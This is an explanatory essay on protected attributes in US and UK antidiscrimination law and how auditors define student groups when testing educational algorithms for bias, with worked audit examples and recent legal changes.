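# Protected attributes in US and UK antidiscrimination law, and how groups are defined for auditing an educational algorithm

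## What a protected group is, and how groups enter an audit

Antidiscrimination law forbids schools, employers, landlords and other bodies from treating people worse because of certain traits. Over several decades, legislators and courts in the United States and the United Kingdom settled on lists of these traits, and both countries' lists include race, sex and disability. A listed trait is called a protected attribute, or a "protected characteristic" in British law. People who share one value of a protected attribute, such as women or disabled students, are a protected group.

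Schools and colleges now leave many decisions to software. Programs predict which students will drop out, score essays, and estimate from a student's answers whether she has learned a skill. Such a program can work better for some students than for others, even if nobody intended it to. To check for this, researchers run an audit, in which they divide the students into named groups and test whether the algorithm's errors or decisions differ between them. The legal lists of protected attributes are an obvious source of groups, but the students for whom a particular program works poorly may share no attribute on those lists.

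### Attribute, group and variable

Race is an attribute, and Black students are a group defined by that attribute. A dataset records race as a variable, such as the number a clerk entered for the box a parent ticked on an enrolment form years earlier.

People often use "protected attribute" and "protected group" interchangeably. American lawyers often say "protected class" for either, and *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Optimal Transport* (2021) notes that they use the phrase both for race as such and for one particular race whose members seek redress. The distinction matters because a law against race discrimination applies to the attribute, so it covers white students as well as Black ones, while an audit has to compare particular groups and can only compare those that somebody recorded.

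Recorded categories leave out a good deal about students' identities. Madaio, Mayfield and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond "Fairness"*, point out that testing for racial bias usually means sorting people's identities into a few fixed labels. A box for "more than one race" groups students who may have very little in common, and Belitz (2023), in *Constructing categories*, uses it to show how a category can hide even the groups it is supposed to describe. Belitz also observes that the "protected class" in a fairness study may be a legal category, any status that might put people at a disadvantage, or a proxy, which is a variable that is not itself protected but correlates with something that is, as postcode does with race. So readers can't assume that the phrase in a technical paper refers to a group protected by statute.

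### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

If a selective school requires a higher entrance score from Black applicants than from white applicants, it is treating Black applicants worse because of race, a protected attribute. American lawyers call this disparate treatment, and British lawyers call it direct discrimination.

Now suppose the school drops the double standard but gives priority to the children of former pupils, nearly all of whom are white. The rule doesn't mention race, and whoever wrote it may never have thought about race, but Black applicants get in less often. Unless the school can justify the rule, this is disparate impact, known in Britain as indirect discrimination.

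Most unfair algorithms belong with the school's second rule, according to Kizilcec and Lee (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, a widely cited introduction to the subject that they first circulated as a preprint. They imagine a college that ranks applicants by the grades an algorithm predicts for them, having learned from the records of earlier students. If the ranking puts one racial group disproportionately low, the likely cause is bias in those records and not a programmer's malice, so they class it as disparate impact. They go further and say that even giving the algorithm race as an input does not amount to disparate treatment if nobody intended to discriminate. This is hard to square with their own example of an admissions office, where considering race directly counts as disparate treatment because the rule is not neutral. (They also make an exception for "holistic review"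 of applicants, which they wrote before the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023.)

Even when race is removed from the inputs, a model can reconstruct it from proxies. Other inputs can also put groups at a disadvantage. Kizilcec and Lee give the example of grades in Advanced Placement courses, college-level classes that only some American high schools offer. A model that rewards these grades disadvantages students who never had the chance to enrol, and those students are disproportionately in low-income districts. In one study they cite, adding race to an admissions model raised both its accuracy and the share of Black applicants it predicted would succeed. An auditor therefore learns rather little from inspecting the inputs and has to examine the model's outputs.

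### An audit of 1,000 students

In a 2023 chapter for the OECD, Baker, Hawn and Lee reduce an audit to two steps: get data on who the students are, then check how the model performs for each group.

A college course has 1,000 students, half of them women. A model flags the students it predicts will fail, and the college plans to give each flagged student a tutor. The auditor runs the model on last year's records, from before the tutoring starts, so tutoring can't have changed who failed.

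| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 500 | 500 |
| Failed the course | 100 | 100 |
| Failed, with a flag | 68 | 72 |
| Failed, without a flag | 32 | 28 |
| Passed the course | 400 | 400 |
| Passed, with a flag | 40 | 40 |
| False negative rate | 32% | 28% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Share with a flag | 21.6% | 22.4% |

The false negative rate is the share of failing students the model did not flag, 32 of 100 women and 28 of 100 men. The false positive rate is the share of passing students it flagged, 40 of 400 in both groups. The impact ratio compares how often each group receives the favourable outcome, regardless of which students failed. Flagged students get a tutor, so being flagged is the favourable outcome here. The model flags 108 of 500 women (21.6%) and 112 of 500 men (22.4%), which gives a ratio of 0.96, where 1 would mean equal rates.

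Suppose the auditor accepts a gap of up to five percentage points in either error rate and any impact ratio above 0.8, and the model passes. She then divides the same students by where they live.

| | Urban | Rural |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 800 | 200 |
| Failed the course | 150 | 50 |
| Failed, with a flag | 120 | 20 |
| Failed, without a flag | 30 | 30 |
| Passed the course | 650 | 150 |
| Passed, with a flag | 65 | 15 |
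| False negative rate | 20% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Share with a flag | 23.1% | 17.5% |

The model performs badly when the same predictions are used to compare rural and urban students. It misses three in five of the rural students who go on to fail. Rural students make up a fifth of the course but half of the students it misses. The rural-to-urban impact ratio is 0.76. None of this showed up in the comparison of women and men because the rural students include about as many women as men, so the missed students were spread across both groups.

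The false positive rate is 10% for all four groups, so an auditor who checked only for needless flags would have passed the model both times. Whether needless flags matter depends on what the college does with flagged students. If it puts them on academic probation instead of giving them a tutor, the favourable outcome is not being flagged. The impact ratio is then 82.5 divided by 76.9, or 1.07, which slightly favours rural students.

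In *Fairness Theatre*, a study of risk prediction at a public college in Ontario, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) note that a struggling student whom the model misses never appears on any adviser's list, while a needless flag uses up a scarce appointment. (Their model predicts success, so they call the missed student a false positive and the needless flag a false negative, the reverse of the labels above.) A needless flag can also hurt the student, since teachers may lower their expectations of her. In Wisconsin's statewide system, the false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students and 18 points higher for Hispanic students than for white students, according to an investigation by the news outlet The Markup, which Privacy International summarises in *Wisconsin schools use early warning system to identify potential dropouts*.

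Someone also has to decide which group is disadvantaged. McConvey and colleagues used 168,550 student records to test six ways of adjusting a model's outputs to make them fairer. Two of these methods favoured groups that were already better off, because the code defined disadvantage by group size.

The measures can also conflict with one another. Kizilcec and Lee call equal flag rates "independence" and equal error rates "separation". They add a third standard, "sufficiency", under which the same share of flagged students in each group drop out. They also show that sufficiency can guarantee little. If 25% of men and 50% of women will drop out, a model could flag every man and only a few women, chosen so badly that just a quarter of them are at risk. This model meets sufficiency, yet every man gets help and nearly all the women who need it get none. When groups drop out at different rates,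 no method can meet all three standards at once, so the auditor has to choose a measure as well as a set of groups.

Real models also pass an audit when students are grouped by one attribute and fail when they are grouped by another. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) audited four neural networks for knowledge tracing, which estimates from a student's answers whether she has learned a skill. Its main measure, ABROCA, is the area between two groups' accuracy curves across every possible cut-off, and zero means the model does equally well for both. On answers from 118,971 students on Eedi, a mathematics platform, the gap between girls and boys was at most 0.004. The gap was 0.018 to 0.023 between pupils who qualified for free school meals or the related pupil premium, a common British marker of poverty, and those who did not, and all four models predicted worse for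 the poorer pupils. The pattern reversed on records from the Open University, where the gap between women and men was 0.015 to 0.019 and the researchers could detect no gap for students from deprived areas.

These gaps are small, and Dang and colleagues don't claim that they harm anyone directly. The results are also less robust than they look from the headline figures. On the Open University data, the researchers had to choose what mark counted as a success. The gap between women and men was statistically significant with a threshold of 40 or 70, at least before correction for the number of tests, but not with a threshold of 60. On Eedi, 71% of students had no record of free-meal eligibility, so the comparison by eligibility that exposed the problem covered fewer than a third of them.

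### Where the groups come from

Kizilcec and Lee discuss the choice of groups in a single paragraph, which makes three claims. One is that the list of groups can come from the law. For countries such as the United States and Britain, they name ten attributes: race, color, sex, age, religion, citizenship, nationality, genetic information, veteran status, and what they call "physical or mental ability".

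They also say that an auditor may extend or modify this list to suit the system being audited. They cite one study that compared urban, suburban and rural students, and another that compared fast and slow learners. They call all of these "protected groups", although neither set comes from the legal list. "Application-specific group" is a clearer name for a group that an auditor compares because a particular algorithm may serve it badly, whether or not any law lists it.

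Kizilcec and Lee also claim that "it is necessary to specify a priori" which groups an audit will cover, which means choosing them before anyone looks at the results. Statisticians call this prespecification. Kizilcec and Lee give no argument for it there.

Madaio and colleagues object to the whole approach, using Kizilcec and Lee as their example. They think it assumes that the software is good for students in general and that only the distribution of the benefit needs checking. But a model could have identical error rates for every group, and it would still be an open question whether a school should be making that prediction. This seems right, but it is a reason to ask questions beyond those an audit covers, and it doesn't help anyone decide which groups to compare.

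Researchers have mostly compared the groups they had data for. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) reports that the most common way to study fairness in educational data mining is to compare a model's accuracy across subgroups. Baker and Hawn reviewed the published studies in *Algorithmic Bias in Education* and found that most looked at race or ethnicity, gender, or the country where the learner lived. They attribute this partly to the perceived importance of those categories and partly to convenience, because American institutions tend to collect the census categories anyway. Baker and colleagues updated the review for the OECD and found that the overwhelming majority of the work still concentrated on sex and a small number of racial and ethnic groups, mostly in the United States.

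Researchers who choose groups by convenience leave out some that the law lists. Baker and Hawn say that both countries protect religion and gender identity, but they found no studies of religious minorities or of transgender or non-binary students. The only study that had looked at indigenous students separately had 44 of them in a sample of more than 14,000, too few for a stable result. They also criticize researchers for treating Asian Americans, or everyone from China, as a single group.

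Researchers seldom justify such choices. In a survey of how fairness papers handle race, only about a fifth gave any reason for the racial categories they used, according to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Medical researchers have a similar habit. In *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI. They warn that groups taken from legal lists can miss the patients at risk in a particular setting.

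Auditors who look beyond the lists need a way to decide which students count as a group, because a difference in accuracy is not enough to define one. Baker and Hawn propose counting only traits that a teacher or designer cannot change. Students who cheat a tutoring program by clicking through its hints distort its estimates of what they know, but they choose to do it, so the resulting errors are not bias against them. Native language, parents' education and where a student lives all pass this test. Learning speed is harder to classify, because teachers spend much of their time trying to change it, yet Baker and Hawn mention it among the traits that researchers have suggested adding.

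Auditors can also group students by how they describe themselves. In *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Affect Detectors with Constructed Categories of Student Identity*, Nasiar, Belitz and colleagues (2025) asked middle-school pupils to answer the question "Who am I?" up to twenty times, and built groups from the answers. They then tested software that infers from pupils' actions in a mathematics program whether they are bored, confused, frustrated or concentrating, scoring it on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For confusion, it scored 0.72 for pupils who described themselves as boys and 0.62 for those who described themselves as girls. The gap was twice as wide between two groups that school forms don't record. The software scored 0.78 for pupils who called themselves things like "nice" or "kind", and 0.58 for pupils who said nothing about how they treat other people. The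 analysis covered only 95 pupils, and Nasiar and colleagues treat the gaps as leads to follow up in larger samples.

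## The attributes that American law protects in education

No American statute contains every attribute on Kizilcec and Lee's list. Congress passed separate laws for fields such as employment and lending, and the attributes they protect differ. The federal statutes that protect students cover race, color, national origin, sex, disability and age. Veteran status, citizenship and genetic information, which are also on the list, come from laws about jobs and health insurance.

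### The statutes that bind schools and colleges

Most of these statutes set conditions that a school accepts when it takes federal money. Every public school district and almost every college takes some, according to the Congressional Research Service's *West Virginia v. B.P.J* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. Most of what follows does not apply to a private school that takes none.

Under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, no person may "be excluded from participation in, be denied the benefits of" or face discrimination under a federally funded program because of race, color or national origin (quoted in the New Jersey School Boards Association's *U.S. Department of Education Rescinds Title VI Regulations*). The statute doesn't mention language, but in *Lau v. Nichols* (1974) the Supreme Court held that San Francisco had violated the Title VI regulations by teaching about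 1,800 Chinese-speaking students in English without helping them learn it.

Title IX of the Education Amendments of 1972 prohibits sex discrimination, with exceptions. Private undergraduate colleges may choose their students by sex, and a religious school is exempt where the law conflicts with its tenets. Title IX regulations also protect pregnant students.

Two statutes cover disability. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 applies to schools that receive federal money. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) applies to public schools and to private schools not controlled by religious organizations, whether or not they receive federal money. Under both, a person has a disability if an impairment substantially limits a major life activity, and since 2008 the statutory list of these activities has included learning, reading, concentrating and thinking. Disability law differs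 from race law in two ways that matter for an audit. First, a student can't claim discrimination for not having a disability, for example because a disabled classmate got extra time. Second, schools must make reasonable changes for disabled students, so treating everyone identically can break the law.

The Age Discrimination Act of 1975 protects people of any age in federally funded programs, whereas the main federal law on age discrimination in employment protects only people aged 40 and over. The 1975 Act has wide exceptions, and a college may rely on a "reasonable factor other than age" even if older students do worse under it.

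The Equal Educational Opportunities Act of 1974 binds only public schools. It covers race, color, sex and national origin, and among other things it forbids failing to take "appropriate action to overcome language barriers" that keep pupils from participating equally. In *Castañeda v. Pickard* (1981), a federal appeals court turned this phrase into a three-part test, which a school can fail without intending to harm anyone. The school's language program must rest on a theory that experts consider sound, the school must provide the staff and materials to carry it out, and after a fair trial, pupils must be overcoming the barrier.

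Federal law only partly protects religion in American education, although Baker and Hawn wrote that both the United States and Britain protect it. Title VI omits religion, but it does protect Jewish, Muslim or Sikh students from discrimination over their ancestry or ethnic characteristics. Under Title IV of the same 1964 act, the attorney general can sue a public college that denies someone admission because of religion. The Constitution also limits religious discrimination by public schools. But a student at a private college who suffers purely religious discrimination usually has no federal education statute to rely on.

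The table sets these attributes beside the ones that Congress listed only for other fields.

| Attribute | Federal statutes that protect students | Other fields where federal law lists it |
|---|---|---|
| Race, color, national origin | Title VI; Equal Educational Opportunities Act | Employment, credit, housing |
| Sex | Title IX; Equal Educational Opportunities Act | Employment, credit, housing |
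| Disability | Section 504; ADA | Employment, housing |
| Age | Age Discrimination Act | Employment (from 40), credit |
| Religion | Title IV, through the attorney general | Employment, credit, housing |
| Genetic information | None | Employment, health insurance |
| Veteran or military status | None in general | Employment |
| Citizenship status | None | Employment |
| Marital status | None in general | Credit |
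| Income from public assistance | None | Credit |
| Familial status (having children under 18 at home) | None | Housing |

A college is also an employer and often a landlord, and in those roles the protections in the right-hand column apply to it. The two entries marked "in general" have narrow exceptions. Colleges must readmit students who leave for military service, and the Title IX regulations stop a school from treating married women differently from married men. Receiving public assistance is the closest attribute to poverty on any of these federal lists, and that protection is for borrowers. The pupils on free school meals for whom Dang and colleagues' models predicted worse would not be a protected group under federal law in an American school.

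### Who can complain, and what they must show

Students, parents and advocacy groups can complain to the Education Department's Office for Civil Rights (OCR). Families often treat OCR as a last resort after local officials fail to fix a problem, according to WTOP's *Trump is shifting special ed, civil rights out of Education Department* (2026). Filing is free, and the person who files need not be the victim, but complaints must normally be filed within 180 days of the event. OCR usually tries to negotiate an agreement with the school. If the school refuses to comply, the government can cut off its funding or sue it.

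In June 2026 the administration moved much of this work to the Justice Department, to which OCR now refers complaints for "evaluation, investigation, and attempted resolution" (Education Week, 2026). The Education Department still decides whether to pursue enforcement and still runs the Civil Rights Data Collection, a national survey of schools, according to the trade publication K-12 Dive. The Daily Record (2026) pointed out that the Education Department must by law investigate every complaint it receives, while the Justice Department's civil rights division chooses its cases. The Education Department said that enforcement would continue without interruption. Families were already suing over how OCR handled complaints after staff cuts in March 2025 (National Center for Youth Law, *Legal Advocacy & Impact Litigation Library*). The department withdrew those cuts in January 2026.

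A student can also sue the school. In *Cannon v. University of Chicago* (1979), the Supreme Court inferred a private right to sue under Title IX, and it has treated Title VI the same way, although neither statute mentions such suits. Plaintiffs under the Age Discrimination Act, and many parents whose complaint is really about special education, must go through an administrative process first. Plaintiffs who win may not receive much money, because *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022) bars damages under these funding statutes for emotional distress, which may be most of the harm a child has suffered.

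*Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) is the larger obstacle for anyone complaining about software. Alabama offered its driving test only in English. Martha Sandoval sued, arguing that the policy had the effect of discriminating by national origin, which the Justice Department's Title VI regulations then forbade. The Supreme Court ruled against her by five votes to four. It reasoned that individuals can sue to enforce Title VI itself, but that the statute bans only intentional discrimination. The ban on discriminatory effects came from regulations, which Congress had authorised in a separate section addressed to federal agencies, and that section gave individuals no right to sue. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the regulations were valid. After *Sandoval*, the ban on racial disparate impact in schools still existed, but only the government could enforce it.

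All other plaintiffs have to prove discriminatory intent. Direct evidence of intent is rare, so courts look at circumstantial evidence under *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), including how heavily the decision falls on one race, the history behind it, and whether officials departed from their usual procedures. Statistics count as evidence but rarely suffice alone. Proving that the decision-maker knew how the decision would affect a group isn't enough either. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a sex discrimination case, the Court required that the decision-maker acted "because of" that effect and not merely "in spite of" it.

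Plaintiffs have to prove less under Section 504 and the ADA. A disabled student can win by showing that the school refused a reasonable change, whatever its motives, although damages usually require proof that the school was at least deliberately indifferent. Some lower courts had held schoolchildren to a higher standard, requiring them to prove "bad faith or gross misjudgment" by the school, until the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement in *A.J.T. v. Osseo Area Schools* (2025).

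### The end of disparate-impact enforcement under Title VI

The federal government gave up its own power to act on racial disparate impact in schools. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order told the attorney general to start repealing or amending the relevant parts of every agency's Title VI regulations, according to the law firm Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule*. It also told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority in the meantime.

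The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations on 10 December 2025. The Department of Education (2026) followed with a final rule that took effect on 24 July 2026, the day it appeared in the Federal Register (91 FR 46733).

Under the old regulations, OCR asked whether a neutral policy disproportionately burdened students of one race or national origin. If it did, the school had to show that the policy was necessary and that no less discriminatory alternative existed. The law firm Nixon Peabody's *Department of Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI* (2026) sets out this test and says that OCR's regulations no longer give it a basis for pursuing complaints that don't allege intentional discrimination. The rule also deleted a requirement that schools take affirmative steps to overcome the effects of their past discrimination.

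The department said that its reasons supported the change both "separately and cumulatively". It argued that Title VI, on its original public meaning, bans only intentional discrimination, and that liability for effects raises constitutional problems, confuses schools and costs them money. The argument about Title VI's meaning has some support in *Sandoval*. In a companion document that repealed civil rights guidelines for vocational education, the Department of Education (2026) quoted the Court's remark that the effects regulations were in "considerable tension" with the Court's reading of Title VI. The constitutional argument is that a school under pressure to even out its numbers across racial groups will start treating students differently by race.

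Kimberly Richey, the assistant secretary for civil rights, made the same point more bluntly in public. "Schools are going to find a way to make the data look right", she told The Daily Signal in *Education Department Strikes Regulations Requiring Racial Quotas in School Discipline*. The Department of Education also said in its announcement that the old provisions let "demographic data alone" establish a violation, which is hard to reconcile with a test that gave the school a chance to justify its policy. Catherine Lhamon, who ran OCR under Presidents Obama and Biden, told Walsh and Sawchuk (2026), in *Education Department Scraps Longstanding Discrimination Rules*, that in some discipline cases her office had looked at a disparity and found no unjustified impact. Richey's point about incentives doesn't depend on this exaggeration. A disparity could not by itself prove a violation, but it could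 trigger an investigation, which a cautious superintendent might well have preferred to avoid.

Sixty civil rights and education groups condemned the rule in a joint statement, reproduced in the National Center for Youth Law's *Civil Rights Groups Condemn Department of Education Final Rule* (2026). They cited discipline and school-closure policies that appear neutral but harm Black and Native American students most. In *McClellan Letter to the Office of Civil Rights*, signed by 20 members of the House of Representatives, McClellan (2026) argued that intent is "rarely overt" and asked what evidence OCR would now accept as proof of it. Ray Li of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund also objected, telling Walsh and Sawchuk that most districts wrote their policies with disparate impact in mind even when the government was not enforcing the rule against it, because a later government might.

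Federal regulations no longer cover disparate impact by race in schools. This is probably the loss that matters most for software, because Kizilcec and Lee put most unfair algorithms in the category of disparate impact. Before July 2026, a district could treat a racial audit of its software as preparation for a possible investigation, but that reason for an audit is now weaker. Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, warned in a statement quoted by K-12 Dive that the change came just as more research was showing that AI in schools was "unintentionally harming students".

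The vocational guidelines, which the department repealed the day before, had required 68 state agencies to collect civil rights data on career and technical courses and to inspect some schools each year. The department said that the racial gaps of the 1970s had closed. This is consistent with its figures for Black and white students, of whom 43.3% and 46.0% respectively earned three or more credits in such courses. The department also included Asian and Pacific Islander students in this "parity", which is less convincing because only 30.2% of them did so. It added that any remaining gap might reflect students' own choices. Auditors also can't determine the cause of a gap between groups from the gap alone, but this is an odd reason to stop collecting data that could help to explain it.

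The critics also objected to the procedure. Agencies normally publish a proposed rule and invite comments, but the department skipped this step by relying on an exemption for matters relating to "grants, benefits, or contracts". Nixon Peabody expected opponents to challenge the omission in court. No lawsuit against the Education Department's rule appears to have been reported by early December 2026. A similar change in credit law has led to at least two lawsuits. *Fair housing groups file lawsuit arguing a federal rule change removes protections* (Casey, 2026) reported the first in May, and Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reported another.

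Title VI still bans intentional discrimination, including a neutral-looking policy that a school adopts to disadvantage a racial group. Section 504 and Title IX are unchanged, and school employees can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main employment statute. Schools must still keep compliance data and give it to the department on request. Nixon Peabody advises colleges that this data may be their best defence against a claim of intentional discrimination, so colleges still have a reason to audit.

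### The meaning of "sex" under Title IX

In *West Virginia v. B. P. J.* (2026), decided on 30 June, the Supreme Court held that "sex" in Title IX and its sports regulations "cannot plausibly be interpreted to refer to anything other than biological sex". B.P.J., a transgender girl in West Virginia who had taken puberty blockers and hormones, wanted to run on her school's girls' teams, but a 2021 state law barred her. The Court upheld that law and a similar one in Idaho. All nine justices agreed that Title IX permits the West Virginia law, but they split six to three on the constitutional question.

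Before this ruling, several lower courts had relied on *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) to read Title IX more broadly. In *Bostock*, the Court held that an employer who fires someone for being transgender discriminates because of sex. The majority in *B.P.J.* called *Bostock* irrelevant to school sports because Title IX lets schools run separate teams for each sex, while employment law generally requires employers to ignore sex.

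Title IX may still protect transgender students in the classroom. In *Bostock*, the Court assumed that "sex" meant biological sex. It reasoned that an employer who fires a transgender woman, but would have kept a woman who was female at birth, has taken her sex into account. Justice Gorsuch, who wrote *Bostock*, made this point in a separate opinion in *B.P.J.*, as the Congressional Research Service notes. A college that rejected applicants for being transgender could face the same argument, and nothing in the sports ruling refutes it. Justice Jackson wrote that the Court didn't need to define "sex" in *B.P.J.*

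The Court also declined to decide whether a state may let transgender girls play on girls' teams. Walsh (2026) counted 27 states with bans like West Virginia's and called the rest of the question a grey area for school leaders. The Trump administration argues that Title IX forbids such participation and has sued California, Maine and Minnesota over it.

Baker and Hawn's statement that both countries protect gender identity is therefore false for American schools when it comes to eligibility for girls' teams, and unsettled for most other purposes, unless state law provides the protection.

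### A tutoring program, statute by statute

Suppose a district that receives federal money buys a mathematics tutoring program for its middle schools. The program estimates which skills each pupil has learned and recommends some pupils for an advanced class. An auditor looks at 400 pupils with similar scores on the state test, 100 each of Black girls, Black boys, white girls and white boys. The program recommended 50% of the white pupils and 40% of the Black pupils, an impact ratio of 0.8. It also recommended 50% of the boys and 40% of the girls. Neither the company nor the district intended either gap.

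The statutes apply to the school district because it receives federal money, but they seldom apply to the company that sells it software. The district is still responsible if the software it buys discriminates, because the Title VI regulations forbid discrimination "directly or through contractual or other arrangements".

Before 24 July 2026, a Black pupil's parents could have complained to OCR about the racial gap, and the district would have had to justify the program or look for a better one. Now the parents need evidence of intent. If the district reads the audit and renews the contract anyway, under *Feeney* its knowledge of the gap alone doesn't show that it intended it. Lowering the threshold for Black pupils would also create a legal risk, because the district would be treating pupils differently by race.

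Under the Title IX regulations, if a test or other instrument that a school uses for guidance puts a "substantially disproportionate" number of one sex into a course, the school must satisfy itself that the cause is not discrimination in the instrument or the way staff use it. This comes close to requiring an audit by sex, and no comparable duty now exists for race. The provision doesn't forbid the disproportion, and a pupil who sues under Title IX still has to prove intent, but OCR could ask the district what it had checked.

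A pupil with dyslexia might get few recommendations because the program counts her slow answers as a lack of skill. She has a stronger legal position than other pupils because the district must give her a reasonable alternative, perhaps by switching off the timing or having a teacher make the decision, and her parents don't have to prove that the program fails dyslexic pupils as a group. An audit may miss the problem if the district has only a few dyslexic pupils.

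Pupils who are still learning English can use the Equal Educational Opportunities Act if the program's word problems keep them from participating and the district does nothing about it. The Age Discrimination Act hardly matters in a middle school, but it would matter if the district used the program in evening classes for adults. Even then, the district could defend a timed exercise as a reasonable factor other than age. Title VI doesn't cover religion, so a pupil who loses her place in the program after missing several days for a religious holiday can't rely on it. The program might also work badly for pupils in the rural half of the district, but none of these statutes lists where a pupil lives as a protected attribute.

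### State lists that go further

State law can change several of these answers. Nixon Peabody names California, New York, Illinois, Massachusetts and Rhode Island among the states where schools may still be liable for discriminatory effects. The clearest example is the Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003, which forbids state and local government from using methods that have the effect of discriminating by race, color, national origin or gender. It also gives individuals the right to sue that *Sandoval* denied them under federal law, so the parents of the Black pupil in the example would have a stronger legal position in Illinois.

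States also protect attributes that federal education law leaves out. California's Education Code protects pupils by religion, sexual orientation, gender identity and immigration status, among others. New York's Dignity for All Students Act, which covers harassment and discrimination in public schools, includes weight. Minnesota forbids educational institutions to discriminate based on marital status or "status with regard to public assistance", so pupils whose families receive welfare are a protected group there.

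These state laws may be vulnerable to federal challenge. Executive Order 14281 also told the attorney general to determine whether federal law overrides state laws that rely on disparate impact, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. The state laws remain in force for now, and some advocates want more of them. On the day the federal rule took effect, Public Advocates' *U.S. Department of Education Guts Civil Rights Protections for Students* (2026) called on California to strengthen its own protections.

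Colorado's 2024 act on artificial intelligence, Senate Bill 24-205, defined "algorithmic discrimination" as unlawful differential treatment or impact on the basis of age, color, disability, ethnicity, genetic information, limited proficiency in English, national origin, race, religion, reproductive health, sex, veteran status or any other classification that state or federal law protects. The act covered systems that play a substantial part in important decisions, and its list of those decisions began with "education enrollment or an education opportunity". Developers and the businesses that used their systems were to take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination, and only the attorney general could enforce the act.

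The 2024 text was due to take effect in February 2026, but in August 2025 legislators failed to agree on a rewrite and postponed it to 30 June 2026. The text shows how broad a list of protected attributes can be. It named limited English proficiency, whereas federal law covers language mostly through national origin, and it extended genetic information and veteran status from employment law to education. It did not include rural pupils or slow learners.

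### Race and sex together

All these lists name attributes one at a time, but a program can fail people who have a particular combination of two. The best-known American case on this is *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976), in which five Black women sued General Motors over layoffs at its plant in St. Louis. The company had hired almost no Black women before 1964 and laid off its newest workers first, so every Black woman hired after 1970 lost her job. The trial court looked at sex and race separately. General Motors had employed women for years, nearly all of them white, so the judge saw no sex discrimination. He told the plaintiffs to take their race claim to another lawsuit against the company, and he refused to let them combine the two claims into what he called a "super-remedy". In 1989 the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw made the case a central example in the article that introduced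 the term "intersectionality".

The ruling is a poor guide to current law. The appeals court upheld the result in 1977 because of a separate rule protecting seniority systems, and said it did not entirely accept the trial judge's reasoning. In *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), a different appeals court held that an employer can discriminate against Black women even if it treats Black men and white women well. *Lam v. University of Hawaii* (1994) applied the same idea to an Asian woman who had applied for a job at a law school, reasoning that Asian women face stereotypes that Asian men and white women do not. In *Frappied v. Affinity Black Hawk Gaming* (2020), another appeals court let women over 40 claim discrimination based on the combination of sex and age.

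Some judges have worried that employers would face a new protected group for every possible combination of attributes. In *Judge v. Marsh* (1986), a federal trial court in Washington, D.C., allowed a plaintiff to combine only two attributes for this reason. Auditors have a similar statistical problem, because every added attribute divides the students into smaller groups.

These are all employment cases, and most arose under Title VII, which lists race and sex in the same sentence. In education, Title VI covers race and Title IX covers sex, each with its own regulations, so a Black girl may have to bring one grievance under two statutes. In the tutoring example, suppose the program recommended 50 of the 100 white boys, 50 of the 100 white girls, 50 of the 100 Black boys and only 30 of the 100 Black girls. The ratios for race and for sex would both be 0.8, as the auditor found. Both gaps would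 come entirely from the lower rate for Black girls, whose ratio against any of the other three groups would be 0.6.

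## The attributes that British law protects in education

Most British antidiscrimination law is in a single statute, the Equality Act 2010, which replaced separate laws on race, sex, disability and several other attributes. It applies to employers, landlords, shops, schools and universities in England, Wales and Scotland, while Northern Ireland has its own laws. A private school must obey the Act whether or not it takes public money, whereas in the United States most of a private school's antidiscrimination duties depend on it taking federal funding.

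### The nine characteristics

Section 4 of the *Equality Act 2010* lists nine protected characteristics: race, sex, disability, age, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage and civil partnership. The list is closed, so judges can't add to it.

"Race" includes colour, nationality, and ethnic or national origins, and the courts have read "ethnic origins" broadly. In *Mandla v Dowell Lee* (1983), a private school in Birmingham had refused to admit a Sikh boy who would not cut his hair and stop wearing a turban. The House of Lords held that Sikhs are an ethnic group because they share a long history and a cultural tradition, even though other people can convert to Sikhism. Jews are also both a religious and an ethnic group. JFS, a Jewish school in London, turned away a boy because the Chief Rabbi did not recognise his mother's conversion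 to Judaism. In *R (E) v Governing Body of JFS* (2009), five of the nine Supreme Court justices held that this was direct race discrimination, despite the school's religious motive, because its admissions test depended on descent.

A racial group can contain smaller racial groups. Bangladeshi pupils and Asian pupils are each a racial group under the Act, so an audit that reports only on Asian pupils as a whole can miss a group that the law protects in its own right. Since 2013 the Act has required ministers to add caste to the definition of race, but they have not done so.

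A person has a disability if a physical or mental impairment has a "substantial and long-term adverse effect" on their ability to do normal day-to-day activities. "Substantial" means more than minor or trivial, and "long-term" generally means at least a year. The Act also protects people who used to have a disability. People "share" this characteristic only if they have the same disability. If an audit uses a dataset with a single column for disability, it groups deaf pupils, dyslexic pupils and wheelchair users together, and their average error rate may differ from the rate for each group.

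Religion includes having no religion, and belief includes any philosophical belief. An appeal tribunal set out criteria in *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), a case about an employee's beliefs on climate change, so that not every opinion would qualify. The person must genuinely hold the belief, and it must concern a weighty aspect of human life, be reasonably serious and coherent, and be worthy of respect in a democratic society. An employment tribunal found in 2020 that ethical veganism met these criteria, though schools are unlikely to record it in their databases.

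An age group can be a single age or any range of ages. A 52-year-old student is therefore in the groups "over 40", "over 50" and "50 to 55", and a gap between age groups can appear or disappear depending on where the auditor draws the boundary.

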